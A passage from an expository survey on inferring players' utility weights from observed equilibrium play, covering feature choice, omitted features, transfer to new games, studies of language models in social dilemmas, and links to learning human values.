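Here NE(w_1, …, w_n) is the set of Nash equilibria when each player i has weights w_i. The union is over all non-negative weights that give each player at least one positive weight. For strong equilibria, Shapley's theorem requires every weight to be positive.

One half of the proof is immediate, because a deviation that improved every feature would also raise any such weighted sum. The other half uses the fact that the average feature vectors a player can reach by randomising form a convex set. If no vector in this set is better than the player's current one on every feature, a hyperplane through the current vector separates the set from all the vectors that are, and the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane gives the weights.

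Suppose the two drivers choose independently. If Driver 2 is on the highway more than half the time, the highway is slower on average for Driver 1 and uses more fuel, so Driver 1 must avoid it. If each driver uses it less than half the time, it saves time but uses more fuel, and some exchange rate between time and fuel makes each driver indifferent. The weak equilibria are therefore all the pairs of frequencies in which both drivers use the highway at most half the time, plus those in which one driver never uses it. They cover a quarter of the possible pairs, so the features alone rule out the rest. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) computes such sets without solving the game separately for each choice of weights.

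The feasible set inverts Shapley's correspondence by starting from the play and collecting the weights. In both cases, the play has to be an equilibrium for some weights, whereas the predictions of Waugh and colleagues have to be safe for every w. This difference matters when the observer adds a feature. If the observer allows for drivers who enjoy the highway, with a non-negative weight on each highway trip, then any pair of frequencies is an equilibrium for some weights, even both drivers taking the highway every day. But fewer predictions are safe. When the drivers split their days evenly between the two ways of taking different roads, the observer could previously predict that both would sometimes take the back road. Now the only safe prediction is the observed play itself, because a driver who cared only about enjoying the highway would object to any extra day off it.

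### What features make possible

A short list of features avoids both extremes. If seven drivers with four routes each share the same weights on four features, an observer has to infer only four weights instead of 114,688 separate utilities. The ratio of two weights also gives the rate at which drivers trade one feature for another, which the observer can compare with other evidence, such as how much drivers will pay to save time.

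Features also let the observer use weights estimated in one game to predict utilities in another. If the observer has weights for minutes of travel and litres of fuel, an engineer can estimate both quantities for a road that doesn't exist yet, and the weights then give its utility. The value that Kuleshov and Schrijvers would estimate for "the highway with three cars on it" doesn't give the utility of a new road.

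The weighted sum is an assumption too. Suppose a driver must arrive within 35 minutes but is late one day in four, when the highway is occupied. The average journey still takes only 25 minutes. If the driver cares about each day's lateness, the observer can add lateness as a feature and keep the weighted sum. If the driver instead applies a non-linear utility function to the averages, adding features doesn't help. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) notes that games between players with this kind of utility need not have a Nash equilibrium.

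### One set of weights or one for each player

Sharing one set of weights lets the observer combine data from all the players, and it makes the model easier to reject. If each driver independently takes the highway on some days and the back road on others, shared weights require both drivers to take the highway equally often. If Driver 1 takes it on 25 per cent of days and Driver 2 on 40 per cent, no shared weights fit the data. Separate weights do fit, with a litre worth 1.4 minutes to Driver 1 and 4 minutes to Driver 2.

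Surprisingly, the driver who uses the highway more seems to mind burning fuel more. This is because each driver's indifference between the roads depends on how often the other takes the highway, so each driver's estimated weights depend entirely on the other's behaviour. An observer who doubts that the drivers are in exact equilibrium shouldn't trust the comparison between their weights.

Separate weights can also be hard to tell apart. In one simulation by Aguirre Salazar and colleagues, the players' true weights were (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6). After 2,000 observations, the best of three methods had an average error of 0.084 per weight, almost as large as the 0.1 difference between the players' weights. In a traffic simulation with eight weights per driver, on quantities such as urgency and the risk of a near-collision, the average error was only 0.017. But seven of each driver's eight true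 weights were 0.05 or less, so even this error could change the order of those weights. All three methods were given the correct features.

Waugh and colleagues modelled six hotel chains in Texas using the same parameters for every chain to limit the number of unknowns. They acknowledged that this incorrectly treated the chains as identical apart from the conditions in each county.

A player's choices may not reflect its own weights. Asadollahi and colleagues study a player who judges results by one set of weights but can choose actions using another, to influence opponents who are learning. Suppose both drivers value a litre at four minutes, but Driver 1 acts as if fuel were free. Driver 1 will then tolerate meeting Driver 2 on the highway up to half the time, instead of a quarter, so Driver 2 is more likely to give way. Driver 1 benefits if that happens, because its time and fuel add up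 to the equivalent of 32 minutes when it has the highway alone, against 38 on the back road. In Asadollahi and colleagues' test game, choosing the weights adaptively raised the share of runs that reached the player's preferred equilibrium from about 50 to 80 per cent. An observer who inferred weights from Driver 1's choices would underestimate how much this driver minds using fuel.

### Leaving out something the players care about

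Suppose again that each driver independently takes the highway on a quarter of days, but that every highway trip causes stress worth 2.5 minutes. On average, the highway saves 5 minutes and burns an extra 1.25 litres. The true indifference condition is

(5 − 2.5)w_t − 1.25w_f = 0,

so a litre is worth two minutes. An observer who omits stress concludes, as before, that it is worth four. The drivers avoid the highway partly because of stress, and the observer attributes all of their reluctance to fuel. The model fits perfectly, with no regret left over, and more days of the same kind would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

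Observing the drivers under different conditions can expose the error. If roadworks raise the back road's time to 40 minutes, these drivers will take the highway on 70 per cent of days. An observer who omits stress will infer 3.5 minutes per litre from those days and 4 from ordinary days. The mismatch could mean that a feature is missing or that the drivers make mistakes. If the observer subtracts a fixed amount of utility for each highway trip and assumes exact equilibrium on both kinds of day, they will infer the correct value of two minutes per litre. But they still can't tell whether the fixed amount reflects stress, a toll or a habit of taking the back road.

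If the observer sees only ordinary days, leaving out the fixed cost gives an exact but wrong answer, while including it gives a range of zero to four minutes per litre, which contains the true value. Omitting a feature that a player's own action can't change, such as the noise from the other driver's car, doesn't distort the other weights.

The harm can be greater when somebody acts on the inferred weights. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that contains only some of the relevant features can produce arbitrarily bad results by the full reward. A city that redesigned the highway using only minutes and litres would accept any amount of extra stress to save a minute. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*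 (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that, for single agents, very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Using more features requires more data, so including every candidate feature isn't a complete solution. For the Texas hotels, Waugh and colleagues had 63 features per county and kept the 23 that most improved a logistic regression. That regression ignored how the chains respond to each other, so the selection may have dropped features that matter mainly through those responses.

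A feature may also improve predictions without being something that players want. Waugh and colleagues modelled an experiment in which four people repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. With expected payoff as the only feature, their method predicted choices much better than logistic regression did. Adding summaries of earlier rounds, such as how often people had entered, improved both methods and narrowed the gap between them. With these added features and little data, logistic regression did best. A weight on past entry probably reflects habit or learning, so an observer shouldn't interpret it as a preference.

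### When the structure of the game is unknown

The observer may not even know whose actions affect whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers consider an observer who sees several games, has a list of candidate structures for each, and must find structures and utilities that explain all the observed play. They prove this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into games. The puzzle is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause might be "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Each clause becomes a game, and each variable becomes a player with two actions, "true" and "false". Each game also has a special player with only one action, who is linked to one of the three players named in the clause, but the observer doesn't know which. The values a player places on the two actions can depend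 on whether that player is linked to the special player.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers choose the observed play as follows:

1. Players named in a clause take the action that would satisfy it. In the example, x and y play "true" and z plays "false".
2. Players not named in a clause have no link in that game. Each plays "true" in one such game and "false" in the others, so they must be indifferent when unlinked.
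3. A condition on the utilities forbids players from being indifferent in every situation, so each must strictly prefer one action when linked.

A player who is linked in two games must therefore take the same action in both. If one clause requires x to be true and another requires x to be false, the observer can't link x's player in both games. Choosing a link for each game means choosing a statement that satisfies each clause, with no two statements contradicting each other. The observer can explain the play if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

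Checking any one combination of links is easy, but 20 clauses allow about 3.5 billion combinations. The difficulty arises because the structure can differ from game to game. If every game had the same structure, the observer could test the candidates one at a time. The observer can also avoid this difficulty when choosing from a list of measured features, by putting them all into one linear program and seeing which weights can be zero, though the data may leave many possibilities.

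### Features that describe other people

Players may also care about what happens to others, so the observer can include the other driver's minutes and litres among each driver's features. Joining an occupied highway adds 20 minutes and a litre to the other driver's trip. Suppose both drivers give each other's minutes and litres half the weight of their own, and each takes the highway on a quarter of days. A litre is then worth 1.8 minutes to them, but an observer who assumes they are selfish will again infer four, so consideration for the other driver has the same effect on the estimate as stress.

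Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed features for people who dislike inequality. With two players, the utility of player i is

U_i = x_i − α_i max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where x_i and x_j are the players' monetary payoffs. The weight α_i measures how much player i dislikes being behind, and β_i how much player i dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β_i is at least zero, below 1 and no greater than α_i. Someone with β_i = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer player. Someone with α_i = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce a richer player's payoff by $1.25.

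In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of a sum of money, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A selfish player would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. Rejecting 30 per cent implies that 0.3 − 0.4α_i ≤ 0, so α_i is at least 0.75. This calculation is simple because the monetary payoffs are known. But the two drivers' costs, and therefore the gap between them, depend on the unknown weights. Multiplying that gap by an unknown α_i makes utility nonlinear in the unknowns. The observer could use separate gaps in minutes and litres instead, but that would be a different theory of what drivers consider fair.

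How much the observer can learn about these weights depends on the game. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some competitive conditions, one selfish player can lead many players who strongly dislike inequality to behave completely selfishly. An observer couldn't then distinguish the selfish player from the others by their behavior.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because selfish players may cooperate to keep others cooperating. In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) had 278 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player could pay 2 units to give the other between 3 and 8 units, depending on the treatment. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance of another, and each intended choice had a 1/8 chance of being reversed.

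Suppose the benefit is 8 units and an observer treats each round as a separate game. A player who gives up 2 units to cooperate then seems to value a unit for the other player at least a quarter as much as a unit for themselves. But a selfish player might also give up the 2 units, to protect a net gain that, without errors, would be 6 units a round over an expected seven further rounds.

To measure altruism separately, Dreber and colleagues also let each participant divide $6 with a stranger from a later session. Participants who gave more also cooperated more in the repeated game when the benefit was 3 units, too small for cooperation to be an equilibrium among selfish players, but not when the benefit was larger. Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, with α = 2 and β = 0.6, explained none of the common strategies better than maximising money did. These results suggest that an observer who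 wants to measure concern for others should use games in which kindness can't bring a later reward.

### Learning the features

Some recent methods try to learn what belongs in the utility function. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that computes the players' joint cost from the situation. The method trains the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in equilibrium. In a test where agents had to move around each other, the learned behaviour performed about as well as the true behaviour and better than a model that ignored interaction.

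A network of this kind can imitate behaviour without providing a usable exchange rate. Even if its last step is a weighted sum of learned features, the weights have no fixed meaning, because replacing the features φ with Aφ and the weights w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w leaves every utility unchanged for any invertible matrix A. For example, a network could learn the single feature "minutes plus four times litres" and give it a weight of 1, which would put the exchange rate inside the feature.

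A more readable alternative is to have a language model write the reward function as computer code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) does this, revising the code until it explains an expert's behaviour. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions performed well in simulated robot control, in navigation tasks and on Android phones. However, the method is for single agents, so it doesn't deal with regret or multiple equilibria.

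In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) asked language models to propose utility functions for individual choices. Proprietary models produced sensible ones, particularly with structured prompts, but open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma struggled. The researchers judged the proposals by fit, plausibility and complexity. The two-driver model without stress would do well on all three criteria.

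In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) also searched for readable programs, but these describe how players choose rather than what they want. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly improve programs, on records of people and language models playing rock-paper-scissors against bots. Judging by these programs, the strongest language models seem to track their opponents' behaviour in more detail than people do. The payoffs were fixed at 3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so the search could explain odd behaviour only by how players learn and decide. A search over utilities might explain the same behaviour as a preference for playing rock. Wang and colleagues caution that their programs may not match the real causes of the players' behaviour.

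An observer who can talk to the agents can ask them about such ambiguities. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a robot learning from human demonstrations. If the demonstrations vary widely on some feature, the person may not care about it, or may care but not have paid attention to it while demonstrating. The robot asks targeted questions to find out which. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses preference questions to settle the weights on such features, but it assumes that the robot already has a list of candidates, which may come from an expert, a learning algorithm or a language model. A robot with only minutes and litres on its list would have no reason to ask a driver about stress. Feik and colleagues also assume known features in their work on games.

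## Do inferred weights predict play in new games?

An observer can test inferred weights by using them to predict play in a game that was not used to estimate them. This is called transfer. In the roadworks example, an observer who assumed exact equilibrium concluded from ordinary days that a litre is worth four minutes. Using this value, the observer would predict that each driver takes the highway 67 per cent of the time on roadworks days, but drivers took it half the time. That prediction is off by 17 percentage points, while predicting the ordinary share of 25 per cent would have been off by 25. The wrong weight still improved the forecast, so a better forecast doesn't prove that the weights are right.

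Besides inferring the weights, an observer forecasting play in a new game has to assume that players will make the same kinds of mistakes as before and, if the game has several equilibria, guess which one they will reach.

### Changing the road network

Waugh and colleagues ran an early transfer test on simulated drivers. Seven drivers each chose among four routes home, and the features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The drivers cared mainly about time and slightly about fuel, and they played a correlated equilibrium chosen to make their total utility high. In this network, the ICE method, which predicts the most random play with no more regret than the observed play, came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations.

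The researchers then changed the game in four ways and compared ICE with logistic regression, which scores each outcome by its features and ignores what drivers could gain by deviating. The table gives the log loss of each forecast, where lower is better.

| Change to the game | ICE | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 3.093 | 4.177 |
| An eighth driver | 3.477 | 4.060 |
| A fuel shortage | 3.137 | 3.498 |
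| Construction on the main road | 2.965 | 3.345 |

The drivers randomise, so even a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities would have lost about 2.7. ICE's loss above that level was between two-fifths and three-quarters lower than logistic regression's. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because Waugh and colleagues report a loss of about 6.8 for a uniform forecast, but under their definition, which uses a base-2 logarithm, a uniform forecast over 16,384 outcomes would lose 14.

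ICE did not get these results by estimating one set of weights and solving the new game. Instead, it requires

R_new(σ̂, w) ≤ κ R_old(σ, w) for every w,

where κ is a positive constant, σ is the observed play in the old game and σ̂ is the prediction for the new one. Any weights that gave the drivers little regret in the old network must give them little regret in the new one as well.

Sometimes no prediction can satisfy this condition. Suppose the two drivers always take different roads, which neither would regret if a litre is worth anything from zero to ten minutes. A speed limit then raises the time on an empty highway from 20 minutes to 25. Drivers who value a litre at ten minutes would now regret any trip on the highway, so the prediction must be that neither driver takes it. But drivers who care only about time would regret leaving it empty. Waugh and colleagues handle such conflicts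 by letting the prediction violate the condition slightly, with a penalty, which makes it a compromise among the weights that fit the observed play.

The fuel shortage is an unusual test because it made fuel matter more to the drivers but left the network unchanged. The old weights were therefore wrong, yet ICE still did better than logistic regression. Some of its advantage probably comes from ruling out unstable play, which helps even when the observer doesn't know the players' exact preferences. The simulation was also favourable in that the observer had measured everything the drivers cared about.

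### Is it worth modelling strategy?

The results for real players were less clear. In the market-entry experiment that Waugh and colleagues analysed, entrants earned 10 − kE on average, where E was the number of entrants and k varied between games. Players who stayed out earned nothing on average. When expected payoff was the only feature, ICE had a large lead over logistic regression, but the lead shrank once both methods could also use summaries of earlier rounds.

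A likely reason is that people in this game respond to what others did before, so a record of past entry lets logistic regression pick up some of the strategic interaction without calculating anyone's regret. An observer forecasting a market that doesn't exist yet has no such record, so the comparison with payoff as the only feature is more relevant to transfer, although Waugh and colleagues made both comparisons within one experiment.

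The data on Texas hotels covered six chains in 40 counties over 15 years. Each quarter, a chain could open a hotel, close one or do nothing. No chain acted in over 80 per cent of the observations, and exactly one did in about 17 per cent. The table shows how much each method reduced log loss relative to a forecast that ignored all county features.

| What the method predicts | ICE | Single-agent inference | Logistic regression |
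|---|---|---|---|
| The actions of all six chains | 6.3% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| The same, in quarters when at least one chain acts | 6.3% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The single-agent method infers preferences but treats each chain's choice as if the other chains didn't respond to it. All three methods were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so ICE was better only at predicting which one would. Strategy should matter most for that prediction, since a county may have room for one new hotel and several chains that could build it.

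The gains are modest. An improvement of 6.3 per cent means that the forecast gave the actual outcome a probability about 7 per cent higher on average, or about a third higher in quarters when some chain acted. The held-out observations came from the same counties and years as the data used for estimation. The test shows that modelling the chains' strategic behaviour improves prediction, but not how they would respond to a new law or competitor.

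### When the solution concept matches the data

An observer who decides to model strategy must still choose a solution concept. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared three methods on pairs of simulated cars that meet at an intersection and either go or wait. One estimates weights by maximum likelihood, assuming a correlated equilibrium. Another assumes that each driver repeatedly responds to the other's last action, with logit mistakes. The third is the older linear program by Bestick and colleagues.

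The average error of 0.017 per weight in the traffic simulation, mentioned earlier, came from applying the correlated-equilibrium method to data drawn from such an equilibrium. On the same 2,000 observations, the logit method had an error of 0.043, lower than the linear program's 0.111 even though the logit method assumed the wrong kind of behaviour. The logit method was less reliable in a simpler game with two weights per player, where its error rose from 0.155 with 500 observations to 0.433 with 1,000, then fell to 0.131 with 2,000. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues link the jump to the estimated precision, which was also unusually high at 1,000 observations.

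In another test, a device drew joint actions from a correlated equilibrium and privately sent each driver an instruction, which the driver always followed. The correlated-equilibrium method predicted 86.4 per cent of actions correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent for the linear program. Since the data came from the kind of equilibrium that the correlated-equilibrium method assumes, this result gives little guidance for cases where the observer doesn't know how drivers coordinate.

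In the last test, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues removed the device and let the traffic simulator determine how the cars behaved. They found that the two correlated-equilibrium methods no longer matched the behaviour well, but they report accuracy only for the logit method, which predicted 72.6 per cent of actions correctly. Estimating each driver's precision instead of fixing it at 1 did not change the accuracy but brought the predicted frequencies of joint actions closer to the actual ones.

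None of these tests measured whether the weights would predict play in a different game. A good fit within a single game where each of two players has two actions is weak evidence that the weights are correct, because the frequencies of the four outcomes contain only three independent numbers. The correlated-equilibrium method can adjust four independent mixing proportions as well as the weights, so it can reproduce many patterns of play with the wrong weights.

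### Recovered rewards can create new equilibria

Inferred weights can fail to predict play in a new game even when the observer has unlimited data and the players are in exact equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a stag hunt. In one version, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer who always sees both hunting stag learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone, but learns nothing about the rewards when the other hunter chooses hare.

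One set of rewards that fits gives both hunters 2 for hunting stag together and −10 for hunting hare together. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 2 and the other gets −1. These rewards create equilibria in which the hunters choose differently, because the hare hunter would still get 2 after switching and the stag hunter would get −10 instead of −1.

If two agents play one of these equilibria in the real game, both get nothing, and the agent hunting hare could gain 3 by switching to stag. The Nash imitation gap is the paper's term for the largest regret that any player has under the true rewards. Barbara and colleagues note that researchers often use recovered payoffs to train policies for the original environment, and that without further restrictions these policies may perform arbitrarily badly there.

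Measured features can limit how far wrong weights distort predictions. If the two drivers always take different roads, an observer might guess that a litre is worth nine minutes when it is really worth four. After the speed limit, the observer would predict that both will take the back road. This is wrong, but either driver would gain only one minute by switching to the highway, because the observer knows how many minutes and litres the switch would involve. The hunters' rewards are not tied to measured features, so the error is not limited in this way.

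Games with several steps add another problem. In such a game, the observer can add the following term to player i's reward without changing any incentive:

V_i(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′),

where V_i is any function of the state, P gives the probabilities of the next state s′ after joint action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. The sum is over next states. The additions cancel over time, but only if the state changes in the way the observer assumed.

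For example, suppose a driver can reach the coast through a northern or a southern town and likes both routes equally. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a recovered reward might subtract 9 for taking the northern road and add 10 for leaving the northern town one step later. That 10 is worth 9 when the driver chooses, so the two amounts cancel. If a new junction then sends the northern road to the southern town, the driver still loses the 9 under the recovered reward but no longer gains the 10. An observer using this reward would predict that the driver avoids the northern road, although the driver doesn't care which road to take. Weights on minutes and litres avoid this error as long as no combination of those features can reproduce these adjustments.

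*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests assuming that players make logit mistakes. Suppose the observer knows that the hunters' payoffs are symmetric and that their precisions are 0.5 and 1, and sees them choose stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag when the other does, and y what a hunter gains by choosing hare when the other does. The logit formula gives

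0.5 × (0.89x − 0.11y) = 1.27 and 0.78x − 0.22y = 2.09.

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which matches the true payoffs and rules out the rewards that created new equilibria. If the hunters had been equally careful and behaved alike, their play would have given only one equation, as the two drivers' play did.

The paper also argues that logit mistakes make the equilibrium unique, so there is no need to choose among equilibria. The two drivers' game is a counterexample because it has a second logit equilibrium. An observer who knew the drivers' weights exactly could still predict the wrong equilibrium.

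### Responses that nobody has seen

An observer could avoid rewards altogether and simply copy what the players did. As the earlier example from Tang and colleagues showed, a mediator can reproduce an expert mediator's behaviour perfectly and still leave an agent with a large incentive to disobey. They explain why by splitting that incentive into three parts. Let J(σ) be an agent's utility when everybody obeys the learned mediator σ, and J(σ, f) its utility when it alone uses deviation f. With σ_E as the expert mediator,

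J(σ, f) − J(σ) = [J(σ, f) − J(σ_E, f)] + [J(σ_E, f) − J(σ_E)] + [J(σ_E) − J(σ)].

The last bracket is zero if the learned mediator gives the agent the same utility as the expert when everyone obeys. The middle bracket is the agent's regret under the expert. Obedient play does not limit the first bracket, which compares how the two mediators direct the other agents after someone has disobeyed.

If the expert's play reaches every state at least a fraction β of the time, standard imitation methods leave a regret gap of at most order

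εuH / β,

where ε is the imitation error, u is the most that one wrong step can cost and H is the number of steps. A state that the expert visits once in a thousand steps can therefore multiply the gap by up to a thousand. Tang and colleagues' two algorithms remove the factor of 1/β. The one that works from recorded play does so by giving more weight to rarely visited states that a deviation would reach.

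An observer who knew the players' weights could work out what the players would do in a state they have never visited. But this requires finding an equilibrium for the rest of the game, and there may be several.

### Language models in three social dilemmas

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) inferred utility weights from one game and used them to predict choices in others. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In every round, the model and a partner each received 10 tokens and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

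- **Public goods game.** The number is a contribution. Each token contributed returns less than one token to the contributor but also pays the partner, and together they receive more than one token.
- **Collective-risk dilemma.** If the two contributions don't reach a threshold, each player may lose part of what they kept.
- **Common-pool resource dilemma.** The number is the effort put into harvesting a shared stock. Heavy harvesting lowers the return on effort and can make the stock collapse.

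Choices also changed an environmental score, which the researchers reported separately from earnings. They used the same utility function in all three games:

U = (1/10) × {w_m[(1 − α)X + αY] − w_q|X − Y| + w_e E}.

X and Y are the total earnings of the model and its partner, and E is the total environmental score. The weight on money is w_m, and the altruism share α is the fraction of that weight placed on the partner's earnings. The weight w_q is positive if inequality lowers the model's utility and negative if inequality raises it. The weight on the environment is w_e. The absolute values of w_m, w_q and w_e add up to 1.

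Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.4 tokens, so a model that cares only about the two players' earnings, with weight α on its partner's and 1 − α on its own, will contribute if 0.8α > 0.4(1 − α), or α > 1/3. In the collective-risk dilemma, even a selfish model may contribute to protect its own tokens. The researchers therefore varied the payoffs, starting inequality, environmental stakes and number of rounds over 500 scenarios per game, so that different motives would favour different choices.

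They estimated the weights together with five kinds of imperfect decision-making. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)p_full(a | s) + ωp_one(a | s)] + ε/11.

In the model, a player lapses with probability ε and picks any of the 11 actions at random. Otherwise, the player looks only one round ahead with probability ω and considers the whole game with probability 1 − ω. The choice probabilities in these two cases, p_one and p_full, both follow the logit formula, with an added bias towards or away from repeating the last action. A player considering the whole game may also discount later rounds. A low contribution could therefore come from selfishness, short-sightedness or habit, and the estimates reflect that uncertainty.

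### Weights that follow instructions

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 persona prompts, each describing in ordinary language what the model should care about. One persona was indifferent to everything, and the other 23 had definite target weights. For each persona, model and game, they collected up to 1,400 plays. They also gave the models 15 tests of the kind economists use to measure preferences, such as a choice between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause.

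The estimated weights were broadly consistent with the instructions. Correlations between targets and estimates were 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests. The averages in the table are weaker evidence that the estimates matched the exact target values.

| Preference | Target | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in preference tests |
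|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism share | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism share | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The games clearly distinguished selfish personas from altruistic ones but barely separated a money weight of one third from a weight of one half. The estimates also depended on the game. Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have put less weight on the environment in the common-pool game, or that game may have revealed the weight less clearly.

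To test whether such departures from the targets were real, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the estimation. Estimating the weights and decision errors together gave better predictions than using the target weights and estimating only the errors. This held on all six measures of accuracy in all three games, so the departures reflected something stable in the models' behaviour. Joint estimation also predicted better than estimating the weights while assuming nearly perfect play.

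### From one game to another

The weights transferred fairly well between games. Weights estimated in one game generally predicted those estimated in another about as well as the persona's instructions did, and sometimes better. The researchers also used the complete model from one game to predict choices in another without refitting it. This model usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a baseline that used the persona's target weights and assumed nearly perfect play. It was slightly less accurate only for Qwen when predicting the common-pool game, and for Muse when going from the common-pool game to the public goods game.

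The transferred model also gave higher probabilities to the language models' choices. Abels and colleagues note that the size of this advantage mostly reflects the other forecaster's assumption of nearly perfect play, which gives almost no probability to mistakes. Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental scores improved in every transfer from the collective-risk dilemma but got worse in every transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. The collective-risk dilemma was the better source for predicting either of the other games, perhaps because it shares features with both.

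These results don't show how much the weights contributed on their own, because the researchers transferred the decision errors along with them. A forecaster with the persona's target weights and the transferred decision errors would have been a stricter comparison. The games were also unusually easy to compare, because the researchers scaled the environmental score in each scenario relative to the range of possible earnings, so a given weight had a similar meaning in all of them. Unlike minutes and litres, many features that an observer might want to compare across games don't keep their meaning without this kind of scaling.

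### From preference tests to games

The preference tests predicted behaviour in the games less reliably. Without a persona, all three models weighted their own money and the recipient's about equally in the tests, but in the games they put almost all of that weight on their own earnings. Their environmental weights were also lower in the games, and their inequality weights were close to zero in both settings.

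One possible explanation is that the models cared equally about others in both settings but planned badly in longer games. To check, Abels and colleagues used the preference tests to predict only the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the tests predicted a fairly even division but both models left their partners with little.

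Each game had only one description and each persona only one wording, so different phrasing might change the estimates. A more basic limitation is that the partners were scripts, and the researchers told each model in the prompt which rule its partner followed, such as always contributing five tokens or copying the model's last choice. Each model therefore faced a planning problem in a known environment, so the researchers didn't need to assume an equilibrium or infer what the model expected its partner to do.

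The experiment therefore doesn't test whether weights carry over when agents learn about each other as they play. In that setting, a model might withhold its tokens in the collective-risk dilemma because it expected its partner to contribute nothing, which would put the threshold out of reach. An observer who misjudged the model's expectation could conclude that it lacked concern for its partner.

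## From the weights of players to human values

A machine that acts on people's behalf needs a description of what they care about, and few people could write a complete one. Many AI researchers therefore want machines to learn people's values from their behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning treats each person as acting alone. Methods for games drop that assumption, but they recover a player's utility weights, which may differ from the player's values.

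### Why it matters that people act among others

People bid, bargain and merge into traffic, and what they do depends on what they expect from others. A sealed-bid auction shows how far wrong an observer can go by ignoring this. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If one of them always bids half their value, those bids fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b from the other wins with probability 2b. A bidder with value v then gains, on average,

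2b(v − b),

which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is thus the best reply to a rival who does the same, and this is an equilibrium. An observer who took the bids at face value would be wrong by a factor of two, however many auctions they watched.

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, showed that an analyst can recover the distribution of values from the bids and the number of bidders, without assuming anything about its shape. Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and g(b) the density of bids near b. With n bidders, a bid of b wins with probability G(b)^(n−1), and maximising (v − b)G(b)^(n−1) gives

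v = b + G(b) / ((n − 1)g(b)).

*Structural Models of Auctions* points out that the analyst can estimate everything on the right-hand side of the formula from bids alone. The analyst uses the formula to turn each bid into a value, then estimates the distribution of those values. In the example, G(b) = 2b and g(b) = 2, so v = 2b. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of bids are below €100, and about 1 per cent fall within each euro around that point. A bid of €100 then implies a value of €140 if there are two bidders but only €110 if there are five, because bidders bid closer to their values when they face more competition.

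Inferred preferences also let an observer assess whether a change would make people better off, which isn't possible with a model that only copies behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated an equilibrium model of the Danish car market and used it to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

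Learning preferences from behaviour can also work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned from 110 million trips what Google Maps users want from a route, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Single-agent methods like this one treat traffic as part of the environment, which is reasonable for one driver among millions but not for two drivers who share a highway.

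### Every reward fits some way of choosing

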